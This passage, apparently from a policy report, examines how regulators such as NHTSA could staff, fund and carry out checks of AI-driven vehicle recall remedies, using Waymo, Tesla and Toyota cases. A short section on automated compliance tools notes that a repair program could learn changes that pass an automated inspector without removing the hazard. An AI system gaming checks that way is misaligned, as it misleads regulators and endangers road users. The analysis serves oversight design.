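Under § 30120(e), a doubtful remedy stays in use until NHTSA has gathered enough evidence to order something else, so a slow investigation favours the maker. If permission to use the update instead lapsed automatically, the burden would shift to the maker, which would have a stronger reason to produce evidence quickly. The regulator would still need discretion over what replaces the update, because the old version may be more dangerous than the new one.

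## Staff, laboratories and outside assessors

A regulator with a legal right to a maker's logs, training records and old software can make use of them only if it has people who can analyse them and somewhere to run the software. To check one fix, it needs statisticians, machine-learning engineers, test drivers, lawyers, a track, a simulator and test cases that the maker hasn't seen.

### What one recall query might take

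Suppose a regulator opens a recall query into the invented fleet that passes stopped school buses. Every figure below is an assumption, meant to give a rough idea of the work involved.

| Task | Assumption | Person-weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Read the maker's documents | 12,000 pages at 300 a day | 8 |
| Reconstruct incidents from video and the cars' logs | 40 incidents, two investigators for a day each | 16 |
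| Calculate failure rates by version and condition | Two statisticians for six weeks | 12 |
| Compare the training data with the test cases | One machine-learning engineer for six weeks | 6 |
| Draw up secret test cases | Two test designers for five weeks | 10 |
| Run 60 cases on a track with both versions | Crew of six, 24 runs a day, plus five days of setting up | 12 |
| Run the simulator and check it against the track | Two engineers for eight weeks | 16 |
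| Handle legal questions, supervise and write up | One person for 20 weeks | 20 |
| **Total** | | **100** |

At 44 working weeks a year, this is about 2.3 years of work for one person. Finishing in eight months, NHTSA's target for a recall query, would take the equivalent of three or four people working full time. But the agency would need well over a dozen people, because the work requires different specialists, including statisticians, track drivers and lawyers.

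The labour costs about $570,000, at $250,000 a year for each person's salary and overheads. The track and instruments cost $100,000, and the vehicles and dummies cost $150,000. Running all 43,200 combinations of conditions on both versions takes 7,200 hours of computing if each run lasts five minutes, which costs about $22,000 at $3 an hour. The total is roughly $840,000.

The estimate depends most on the number of incidents. NHTSA's original Autopilot investigation covered 956 crashes. At two person-days each, reconstructing them all would take one person almost nine years.

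More money can't shorten every delay. NHTSA gave Tesla eight weeks to answer its questions about the Autopilot remedy, and the hypothetical fleet would still need 15 weeks to collect 30,000 encounters.

The regulator also needs computers that can hold the evidence. In its letter to Tesla, NHTSA asked for a record of every car, including its software versions and the dates of its driver warnings, in a format compatible with Microsoft Access 2010. Access limits a database to two gigabytes, which is probably enough for a list of cars, but the raw camera recordings from a single driverless car could exceed that within minutes.

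### What NHTSA has

NHTSA lost about a quarter of its staff in 2025. It first laid off 4% of its workforce of about 800, which had grown by 30% under President Biden, according to Shepardson's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Laid Off 4% of Staff, Spokesperson Says* (2025). Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Shedding More Than 25% of Employees* (2025) reported that far more people then took financial incentives to leave. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the department had not cut any safety-critical employees.

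NHTSA's *Budget Estimates Fiscal Year 2027* gives the official staffing figures in full-time equivalents, so two half-time employees count as one. The Congressional Research Service's *NHTSA's Authorities and Rulemaking Process* (2026) and USAFacts, a statistics website, count individual employees.

| Period | NHTSA staff | Count |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, at the peak | 790 | Employees |
| Fiscal year 2025 | 782 | Full-time equivalents |
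| January 2026 | 554 | Employees |
| May 2026 | 545 | Employees |
| Fiscal year 2026 | 590 | Full-time equivalents, as budgeted |
| Fiscal year 2027 | 544 | Full-time equivalents, as requested |

Most of the drop planned for 2027 comes from the department moving computing, purchasing and personnel work to a central office. The 2026 budget has 603 posts but only 590 full-time equivalents, which suggests that NHTSA expected to fill some posts partway through the year. In May, the agency was still well short of 603.

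These totals include people who run road-safety grants and campaigns against drunk driving. Staffing under the account that pays for vehicle safety, including work on defects, fell less steeply, from 484 full-time equivalents in 2025 to 390 in 2026. The budget doesn't divide this figure by office, so it doesn't show how many people investigate defects or specialise in automation. In the most recent detailed count, the department's inspector general found 88 people in the defects office's main divisions in 2021.

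Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat who opposed the cuts at NHTSA, told a hearing that the agency's automation office had just four people at one point (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Warns Trump Administration Gutting of NHTSA Puts Americans at Risk*). At the same hearing, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith also described the office as very small. NHTSA said in June 2025 that it was strengthening the office and had enough staff for all its safety-critical work (Carrier Management, 2025).

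It is less clear whether the cuts reduced the number of investigations. Cantwell said that NHTSA started 41% fewer "recall investigations" in 2025 than in 2024. But in *Open for Business*, the law firm Sidley counted 28 new defect investigations from mid-March to the end of November 2025, compared with 21 in the same months of 2024. Sidley's count leaves out the first two months of the new administration, when NHTSA opened only one. Cantwell and Sidley were probably counting different things. For the investigations Sidley counted to have fallen by 41% over the full year, NHTSA would have had to open at least 28 in the other three and a half months of 2024, which is unlikely.

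Money for the work has also fallen. NHTSA's enforcement programmes, which cover defects, recalls, safety standards and odometer fraud, had $20.3 million in 2024 (NHTSA, *Budget Estimates Fiscal Year 2026*, 2025) and $15.7 million in 2026. Salaries come from a separate budget. Vehicle safety research had about $107 million in 2026, but $70 million of that was extra money from the 2021 infrastructure law, and the 2027 request includes none. The amount for 2027 depends on a new transport law.

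NHTSA's researchers are developing some of the tools that a recall query would need. NHTSA (2026) describes track tests that mix real and virtual objects, which could put a simulated child in front of a real car. The researchers are also working on an independent trip recorder, which would let the agency check a maker's logs against its own measurements. NHTSA's research on how to validate the AI in driving systems was still "introductory" in March 2026.

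NHTSA also has no performance standard for driverless cars. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said in a speech that no government had yet written objective performance requirements strict enough to serve as a US safety standard (Morrison, in *National AV Safety Forum*). The agency is working on minimum standards. Until it has them, investigators must justify a pass mark for each case.

European bodies that oversee AI models are small too. In 2025 the European Commission said its AI Office had more than 125 staff, including lawyers, economists and administrators, and the UK AI Security Institute reported more than 100 technical staff. Neither is responsible for investigating car defects.

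### Why investigations were slow before the cuts

NHTSA's investigations ran late even when its staff was growing. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023) examined 27 investigations from 2018 and 2019 and found that 26 had missed the agency's own targets. Recall queries had been open for an average of 488 days, four times the 120-day target then in force and twice the current target of eight months. Eleven of the 27 investigations were still open when the auditors calculated the averages, so the true averages were longer.

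The main divisions of NHTSA's defects office grew from 54 people in 2016 to 88 in 2021. But the number of preliminary evaluations the office opened each year hardly changed, averaging 18 before 2018 and 17 afterwards. The extra staff may still have made a difference, because makers often recall a product after informal discussions with NHTSA, before it opens a case.

Much of the delay came from management. In April 2021 a manufacturer asked for more time to answer a letter, and NHTSA's managers agreed the same month. Nobody told the investigator, who didn't draft the memorandum recording the extension until October, four months after the answers were due. Staff also blamed a flood of correspondence, slow internal approvals and long exchanges with manufacturers. They kept evidence in several unconnected databases. Of the 24 case files subject to the documentation requirement, 22 lacked some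 documents.

Automotive Fleet's *DOT Audit Criticizes Federal Safety Investigations* (2015) reported that auditors had criticised the office's data analysis, staff size and training. GAO, the audit office of Congress, later found that the Transportation Department hadn't fully assessed whether its staff in key areas had the skills to oversee automated technology. In *Oversight of Department of Transportation Programs and Activities* (2026), Behm told Congress that NHTSA's special crash investigations still needed better procedures for collecting data.

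Hiring specialists is necessary but may not be enough. A statistician can't calculate a failure rate if the mileage data are in another office's database, and a finished analysis doesn't help the public until someone signs it.

### Borrowing NASA's engineers

NHTSA faced a similar shortage of skills in 2010, when drivers reported that their Toyotas had accelerated on their own. Toyota had already recalled millions of cars because the accelerator pedal could stick or get trapped by a floor mat. But some drivers and safety campaigners suspected the electronic throttle, which uses software to control how far the throttle opens. NHTSA didn't have enough experts in electronics and software to determine whether they were right.

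In March 2010 the Transportation Department asked NASA to examine the throttle. It also asked the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering, to study electronic controls in cars more generally. It expected the two studies to cost about $3 million, including the purchase of cars that drivers had complained about.

NASA's engineers analysed more than 280,000 lines of Toyota's code, looked for combinations of faults that could open the throttle, and exposed cars to electromagnetic interference. NHTSA's own laboratory in Ohio also tested cars. In February 2011 NASA reported that it had found no electronic fault that could cause the dangerous high-speed acceleration drivers had described. It warned that this didn't prove the electronics weren't the cause, because no realistic amount of testing could rule out every error in a system that complex.

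The National Academies published *The Safety Promise and Challenge of Automotive Electronics* in January 2012. Its committee thought NHTSA had been justified in closing the investigation, but was troubled that the agency could not answer questions about electronics convincingly without NASA. The committee thought NHTSA could not realistically employ experts in every relevant field. It recommended a standing committee of outside specialists, a full review of the defects office's staff and methods, and wider use of recorders that store data from just before a crash.

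The government followed only some of this advice. In 2012 Congress told NHTSA to set up a council on vehicle electronics and software, but the council drew on the agency's own staff rather than outsiders. NHTSA also created a research division for electronic systems. It proposed a rule requiring crash recorders in all new cars and light trucks, then withdrew it in 2019 because nearly all already had one. The 2015 audit's criticism of staff training suggests that the defects office itself had changed less.

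NASA's engineers also depended on Toyota for information. In 2013 an Oklahoma jury held Toyota liable for a fatal crash after Michael Barr, a software expert working for the plaintiffs, testified about flaws in the throttle's code. Barr said NASA had wrongly believed that part of the computer's memory was protected against errors. His testimony shows how a capable team can reach a conclusion from an incorrect description of the product. It doesn't establish that software caused the other incidents, and NHTSA never found that it had.

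Toyota later forfeited $1.2 billion for hiding information about defects from NHTSA, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General. That case concerned the mats and pedals, not the electronics. Still, a regulator that borrows experts should have them test the product directly where possible instead of relying on the maker's account of how it works.

With a learned model, a borrowed team would spend less of its time reading code and more on test cases, training data and logs.

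### Four ways to supply the missing skills

#### A laboratory of the regulator's own

NHTSA's laboratory found no difference in when Tesla's warnings began. California's air regulator had results on Volkswagen's remedy two months after its first test. An in-house laboratory can start work quickly, keep its test cases secret and build on what it learned from earlier cases. But the agency has to fund it even in years with few cases, and governments pay machine-learning engineers far less than AI companies do.

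Understaffing can also weaken inspections without anyone noticing. Behm reports that a third of inspector posts were vacant at the US aviation regulator's office overseeing United Airlines. To save resources, the regulator sometimes uses video for inspections that would normally require a visit. Its risk models don't account for the added uncertainty, so a remote inspection looks as reliable in the data as one done in person.

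#### Experts from elsewhere in government

Borrowing experts from another agency suits a problem that comes up once in a decade. NASA's team had no stake in Toyota's sales and took about ten months, including the time to learn how the throttle worked. But borrowed experts take most of that knowledge with them when they leave, and if a company releases software every six weeks, its software may need checking again before those experts are available.

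The UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, provide a more permanent source of government expertise. Their testers try to get past an AI model's safeguards and tell the developer how they succeeded. After the developer changes the safeguards, the same testers can vary the attack to find out whether the developer has fixed the weakness or only blocked the examples in their report. But both bodies generally test by agreement with the developer, so they can't replace a regulator that can demand access and order a better remedy.

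#### Accredited private testers

A regulator can approve private companies to do the testing, as the EU does for many medical devices. This adds capacity quickly, and a laboratory that works for several regulators can afford specialist equipment. But the maker usually chooses and pays the tester, as Meta did with Guidehouse, so a tester known for failing products may lose customers.

Good experimental evidence shows that the way auditors are chosen, paid and checked affects what they report. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, randomly assigned some factories to a system in which the researchers chose the auditor at random, paid a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other staff repeat some of the measurements. Auditors under the old system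 often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. Those under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the source of the money. Measuring smoke is also simpler than testing a driverless car. But a regulator could copy the whole arrangement by charging the maker a fee, choosing the tester itself and repeating a sample of the tests. The estimated $840,000 comes to about $290 for each of the 2,895 vehicles in the Waymo recall query, or 41 cents for each of the two million cars in Tesla's Autopilot recall.

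#### Assessors inside the company

Some AI companies now let outside organisations work inside them. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

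OpenAI described a similar arrangement in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). It has agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with a defined scope of work. The four groups publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

The main advantage of having people inside the company check a remedy is that they can see what the company tried before the remedy passed. They may learn that nine earlier versions failed, or that engineers disagreed about the cause of the defect. An outside tester would see only the finished version and whatever records the company kept.

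The powers to redact and delay are reasonable if they protect details that would help an attacker, but more troubling if they can be used to remove a failure rate. A regulator could guard against this by receiving the full report immediately, even if the public version comes out later.

Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom US bank regulators station inside large banks. Those examiners are public employees with legal powers, whereas METR's staff work under an agreement with the company. An assessor that depends on a company's permission has a reason to stay on good terms with it. METR also works inside both companies, so it could lose much of its access to the industry in a dispute with either.

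Public employees can become too close to a company as well. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, reviewed how the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had supervised banks before the financial crisis, and found its staff too deferential to them. Moving examiners to a different company every few years reduces this risk but wastes some of what they learned about the previous one.

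The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would put government evaluators inside AI companies whether or not the companies invited them, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. The government would also have to compete with the companies for people with the right skills.

#### Choosing between them

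| Source of testing | Who usually pays | Speed | Main conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house laboratory | Taxpayers | Fast once it exists, but slow to build | Political pressure on the agency |
| Borrowed government experts | Taxpayers | Months, if the experts are free | Few, but the experts' own agency comes first |
| Accredited private tester | Often the maker | Fast if it has the equipment | The tester wants repeat business |
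| Assessor inside the company | Depends on the agreement | Fast, with access already in place | The assessor wants to keep its access |

No method of paying testers guarantees their honesty. Behm describes a Massachusetts police sergeant who took bribes, including a snowblower and a new driveway, to pass at least three dozen applicants for commercial driving licences. Some of them had failed the test or never taken it. Having different staff repeat a sample of tests would help to catch this kind of fraud, whoever employs the tester.

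A regulator probably needs a small permanent team that can design a test, read a training record and recognise a bad analysis. It can then hire private laboratories for track work and borrow experts for unusual problems. Without such a team, it can't tell whether the outsiders did the job well. The Academies similarly advised NHTSA to use outside specialists and review its own staff.

### How much software could do

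AI tools could take over part of this work. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) proposes automating both the check and the repair. A program called the Inspector would examine an AI system and report any breach of the law. Another, the Mechanic, would change the data, code or weights to correct the breach, then run the Inspector again, repeating this until the Inspector found no breach.

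They argue for automation on the grounds that AI systems change too quickly for people to keep up. The maker may release another version before an inspector finishes a manual review. Waymo's software releases show that this is a problem for recalls. But the paper only sets out a design for future research and doesn't test a working system.

The Inspector would need complete, current and verifiable information about the system. Marino and Lane acknowledge that verifying information from an untrusted source, without direct access to it, is still an open problem. They worry most about false passes, in which the program clears a system that breaks the law, because nobody then repairs it.

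The repair cycle could make false passes more common, because each new attempt is another chance to pass by luck, as when a maker retries a failed test. A Mechanic that learned from each result might also find changes that pass the Inspector's test without removing the hazard, so the regulator would need a separate test that the Mechanic never sees.

Automation looks more promising for the routine parts of a recall query. Software can search documents, sort video clips, match incidents between two lists and rerun old tests on every release. Of the 100 person-weeks in the estimate, 58 are for documents, incidents, statistics, training records and simulation. If tools halved that work, the total would fall to 71 person-weeks. If they did nine tenths of it, about 48 would remain, mostly for designing tests, running the track, and legal and supervisory work. Tools may eventually help with much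 of that too, but officials would still have to defend the decision at a hearing.

Staff would also have to check the tools, which they could do by planting known problems in a set of files and counting how many each tool finds. By the 3/*n* rule, a tool that found all 300 planted problems could still be missing up to 1 in 100. The planted problems would have to resemble real ones, which is hard to ensure when the aim is to find failures that nobody has thought of.

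A regulator's choice of tool can create a conflict of interest. If a regulator investigating a chatbot uses an AI model from the same company to read the evidence, that model could share the chatbot's blind spots. Using models from different companies would reduce the risk, though models trained on similar data may still make the same mistakes. A person should watch the video of any incident that decides a case.

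## Restricting use while a remedy is unproven

A regulator may need months to find out whether a remedy works, and in the meantime somebody has to decide where and when the product may run. An operating limit, such as keeping driverless cars off freeways, prevents the failure by keeping the system out of situations where it happens, but leaves the model unrepaired. Such a limit is much easier to verify than a change in learned behaviour.

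### Why a limit is easier to check

If a maker agrees to keep its cars off freeways, a regulator can check by comparing the cars' location logs with a map of the freeways. Each recorded position is either on a freeway or not, so the regulator doesn't need to estimate a failure rate. If the maker leaves trips out of the logs, a single video of a car on a freeway is enough to expose the omission.

If the maker promises instead that its cars will recognise closed lanes, the regulator needs about 30,000 approaches to closed lanes without a failure to support, by the 3/*n* rule, a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. It may have to start the count again after the next release. The freeway limit also works whether the fault lies in the car's perception, its planning or a remote worker's advice, because a car that stays off freeways can't enter a closed freeway lane.

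A restriction on use may fail if the car needs the faulty model to obey it. For example, a car that fails to recognise a construction zone can't follow an instruction to stay out of it. A list of planned closures would help because it doesn't depend on the car's cameras, but it wouldn't include a lane that police had just closed after a crash. California's 2026 rules partly fill that gap. Emergency officials can electronically order a company's fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. A car travelling at 60 mph covers two miles in that time, so an order would keep later cars away from a crash scene but perhaps not the first.

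Restrictions on use can also move the danger elsewhere. Cars barred from freeways make the same trips on city streets, which have more pedestrians and junctions.

### Floods, then freeways

Waymo relied on such limits repeatedly in 2026. On 20 April an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed and drove on. That day Waymo used weather-based controls and map changes to restrict where its cars could go. Four days later its safety board decided on a recall.

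This interim restriction avoided the fault because it didn't depend on how a car responded once it reached the water. But it would do little to protect cars from flooding caused by a burst water main on a dry day. It is also hard for an outsider to check, because Waymo described the excluded conditions only as those with "an elevated risk" of flooding on faster roads. To tell whether a car had violated the restriction, NHTSA would need the list of roads and the weather readings at which Waymo stops using them.

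On 11 and 19 April, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past freeway ramp closure signs into planned construction zones six times. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars received information about closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, and in June it recalled 3,871 cars.

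Waymo explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that its cars had failed to recognise the construction zone, had put too much weight on avoiding another hazard on the freeway, or both. The new software was meant to correct both faults and to slow the car when it detected that it might be in a construction zone. Waymo also changed how it identified planned closures and let its remote staff do more to help a car that had entered one.

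Waymo lifted the limit before NHTSA had much chance to examine the remedy. It began installing the software on 16 June and returning its cars to freeways on 25 June. NHTSA's letter of 17 June, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), still described the remedy as under development. Waymo filed a fuller description of the remedy on 2 July but included no test results. Barmann (2026) reported in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* that freeway rides for the public resumed in Phoenix at the end of July, with the Bay Area and Los Angeles due to follow within days.

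### California's ban and the November recalls

Waymo's next filing on closed lanes lists eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 5 November three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic.

*Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo made a change on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Three days later, three more cars drove into lanes that cones marked as closed for construction. If the change worked by steering cars away from closures Waymo already knew about, it had the weakness described above, since it would not help with unknown closures.

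On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's driverless-car permits, barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. It restricted both the deployment permit and the driverless-testing permit, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). A department spokesperson, quoted in Long Beach Post's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), called the freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety". By 17 November Waymo had also stopped driverless freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the ban didn't apply.

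The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. Potter adds in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the department wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Neither account gives a failure rate or an amount of driving that would count as proof. The ban at least rightly puts the burden of proof on Waymo. Under the federal recall in June, Waymo decided for itself when to go back.

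*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, each apparently covering its whole driverless fleet of 4,488 cars. One, numbered 26E086, concerns closed freeway lanes. It had no final remedy at the end of November, and the interim remedy was to keep the cars off freeways.

The other recall covers manual traffic control, when a police officer directs traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that it followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions and something then briefly hid the officer. Waymo finished installing the update for this recall on 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed.

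The recall with no final remedy is the easier one to check, because anyone can see whether a driverless Waymo is on a freeway. It is harder to check whether the car will stay stopped when a van hides an officer's raised hand, because an observer can't tell that by looking at the car.

### Whether the June defect came back

The May and November defects look the same when judged by outcome, because in both months cars drove into freeway lanes coned off for construction. The California department treated them as one problem. Its spokesperson noted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* that the November incidents came after corrective actions for "similar incidents" on 18 May.

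The causes overlap at least partly. In its June filing, Waymo blamed a failure to recognise construction zones or a misjudged priority. In the November filing, as quoted by Wilkins, it blamed "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. Both explanations involve recognition, which the June software was supposed to improve. Only the cars' internal records could show whether the same weakness remained or a new one had replaced it.

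The June recall covered only Waymo's fifth-generation system, but the November recall also covers the sixth. Waymo described the vehicles outside the June recall as incapable of driverless freeway driving, so it seems to have extended freeway driving to the sixth generation between June and November, while the remedy on the fifth was still unproven. An entry by a sixth-generation car would not count as a recurrence under the June recall's terms, even if the software had made the same mistake.

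This was probably the same defect, at least for the fifth-generation cars. Because Waymo filed a new recall, the June recall still counted as complete.

The counts can't show whether the June software helped. Waymo listed 13 entries into closed lanes in the 38 days to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days to 9 November, but it gave no freeway mileage for either period, and restrictions were in force for part of the first. The entries came in groups, seven on one day, so there were far fewer than 24 independent failures. If the November list is complete for the period after the June remedy, Waymo's cars went 14 weeks after their first return without entering a closed lane, and a regulator relying on that record would have concluded in September that the remedy worked.

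### The choices

| Restriction | What an outsider can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full withdrawal | Whether any car is in service | It yields no evidence about the remedy in use |
| Limits by place or time | Location logs, against a map and a clock | The fault may also occur elsewhere |
| Human supervision | Whether someone is at the wheel, and how often they take over | People stop paying attention |
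| Staged return | Exposures and failures at each stage | Other road users bear the risk of the early stages |

Full withdrawal makes sense when a hazard is serious and could arise anywhere. If a fault occurs only on freeways, full withdrawal would also remove the cars from streets where they had no known problem.

Supervision works well alongside a limit on use because it produces evidence. Waymo kept testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel after the ban, according to Potter. Each time a specialist has to steer a car away from a closed lane, the maker records a failure without anyone having entered the lane. The records need careful interpretation, since a cautious specialist may take over before it is clear what the car would have done. Remote supervision is weaker. In January, a Waymo drove past a stopped school bus because a remote worker gave it a wrong answer.

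### A staged return

Waymo already expands in steps, with closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads, as Paoletto (2026) notes in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. It also returned to freeways city by city in July. But a few days between cities is too little time to reveal a rare failure. Each stage needs a set number of exposures and a rule for stopping.

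A hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars used to enter 5 of every 1,000 closed freeway lanes it approached. The maker has new software, which passes if the cars enter fewer than 1 in 1,000. Each day, each car drives 100 freeway miles and approaches one closed lane. In the table, a good remedy fails 1 time in 5,000, and a poor one fails 1 time in 1,000, just missing the pass mark.

| Stage | Approaches required | Stop at | Time needed | Good remedy passes | Poor remedy passes |
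|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 cars with a specialist at the wheel | 6,300 | 3rd failure | 63 days | 87% | 5% |
| 100 driverless cars in one city | 3,000 | 2nd failure | 30 days | 88% | 20% |
| All 1,000 cars | 10,000 | 6th failure | 10 days | 98% | 7% |

In the first stage, a failure is any approach where the specialist has to keep the car out of the closed lane. If the new software changed nothing, the third failure would come after about 600 approaches, or six days, with a specialist present each time. If all 1,000 cars instead returned to service immediately without drivers, they would enter about five closed lanes a day. Even if the specialists took over so early that they hid the fault, the second stage would stop after about 400 approaches and two entries into closed lanes.

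The stages cause a delay of nearly 15 weeks, and a good remedy passes all of them only about 75% of the time. A stop should therefore lead to an investigation of the failures rather than automatic rejection.

The plan also needs to account for the patterns in Waymo's record. Several cars may enter the same closure on the same night, so the regulator should count each closure only once a night, which makes the stages longer. A new release should restart the current stage. The last stage also needs a minimum length, because ten days is far too short to include different seasons and types of roadworks.

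California's rules for new permits are a partial precedent. They require makers of light vehicles to complete 50,000 miles of testing at each phase (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). In the invented fleet, that distance would include only 500 closed lanes. If the cars handled all 500 without a failure, the upper bound on their failure rate would still be 6 in 1,000, so the test couldn't rule out that they were as bad as before the repair. After a recall, the regulator should set the required exposure in encounters with the hazard, not miles.

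### The dispute over school hours in Austin

The Austin school district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the streets for about eight hours each school day until the company fixed the school bus problem. In November 2025, Topka at NHTSA asked Waymo whether it had stopped operating during those hours or planned to. Waymo refused the district's request. The district's police chief said of the company, "They did not agree with our risk assessment."

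Koopman argued that Waymo should have excluded stopped school buses from its operating domain until it could prove to school districts that the problem was gone, and suggested several ways to do this:

- keep away from scheduled bus stops around the scheduled times
- avoid known bus routes, or track the buses themselves, since the district has had a tracking app since 2016
- treat every stopped school bus as loading, whatever its lights show
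- put a safety driver in cars that operate near school buses.

The first two are the easiest to verify because they don't require the car to recognise anything. The third still fails if the car mistakes the bus for a truck.

Koopman also objected on moral grounds that a human driver couldn't contest a ticket for passing a school bus by citing an excellent record elsewhere, and that the children had not agreed to the risk Waymo was taking.

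Waymo responded by citing its overall safety record. If its cars injure fewer people than human drivers, suspending the service could cause more injuries than it prevents, because some passengers would travel with human drivers instead. This is a serious argument, and a rough calculation shows what it depends on.

Assume that Waymo's 200 or so cars in Austin each drive 80 miles during the requested hours on 180 school days, or 2.9 million miles a year. At the national rate implied by Kalra and Paddock's figures, about 0.77 reported injuries per million miles, human drivers would injure 2.2 people over that distance. Waymo claims 82% fewer injury crashes, which would mean about 0.4 injuries. If human drivers replaced every mile, the suspension would therefore cause about 1.8 extra injuries a year. It would also prevent about 54 passings, at the autumn 2025 rate of 1.5 a week over 36 school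 weeks. The suspension reduces total injuries only if more than this share of passings would injure a child:

1.8 / 54 ≈ 3.3%, or one in 30

None of the 24 recorded school bus passings in Austin injured anyone, but the true share that cause injury could still be as high as about 12%, so the record can't settle the question. The calculation also favours Waymo by ignoring that some passengers would walk, take a bus or wait, and disadvantages it by ignoring that the replacement drivers would sometimes pass school buses too.

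If a narrower limit kept the cars away from scheduled stops, removed only 5% of the miles and prevented the same passings, it would cause about 0.09 extra injuries, and the break-even share would fall to about one passing in 600. Rerouting the cars along another street would cause even fewer extra injuries. Waymo's overall record is therefore a reasonable argument against an eight-hour suspension but a poor one against a short detour around a bus stop. The case for either limit was strongest in the winter of 2025–26, while the passings continued. It is weaker if, as Waymo says, its cars have had no citations since March.

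To decide between the two sides, a regulator would need injuries per mile for Waymo and for human drivers on the same streets at the same hours. It would also need the number of passings per encounter for each software version, and the car's speed and distance from the nearest child in each passing to help estimate how often a passing would cause an injury. Waymo has the data for its own cars. It is harder to know what passengers would do without the service, but Waymo could suspend it during school hours on alternate weeks and ask them.
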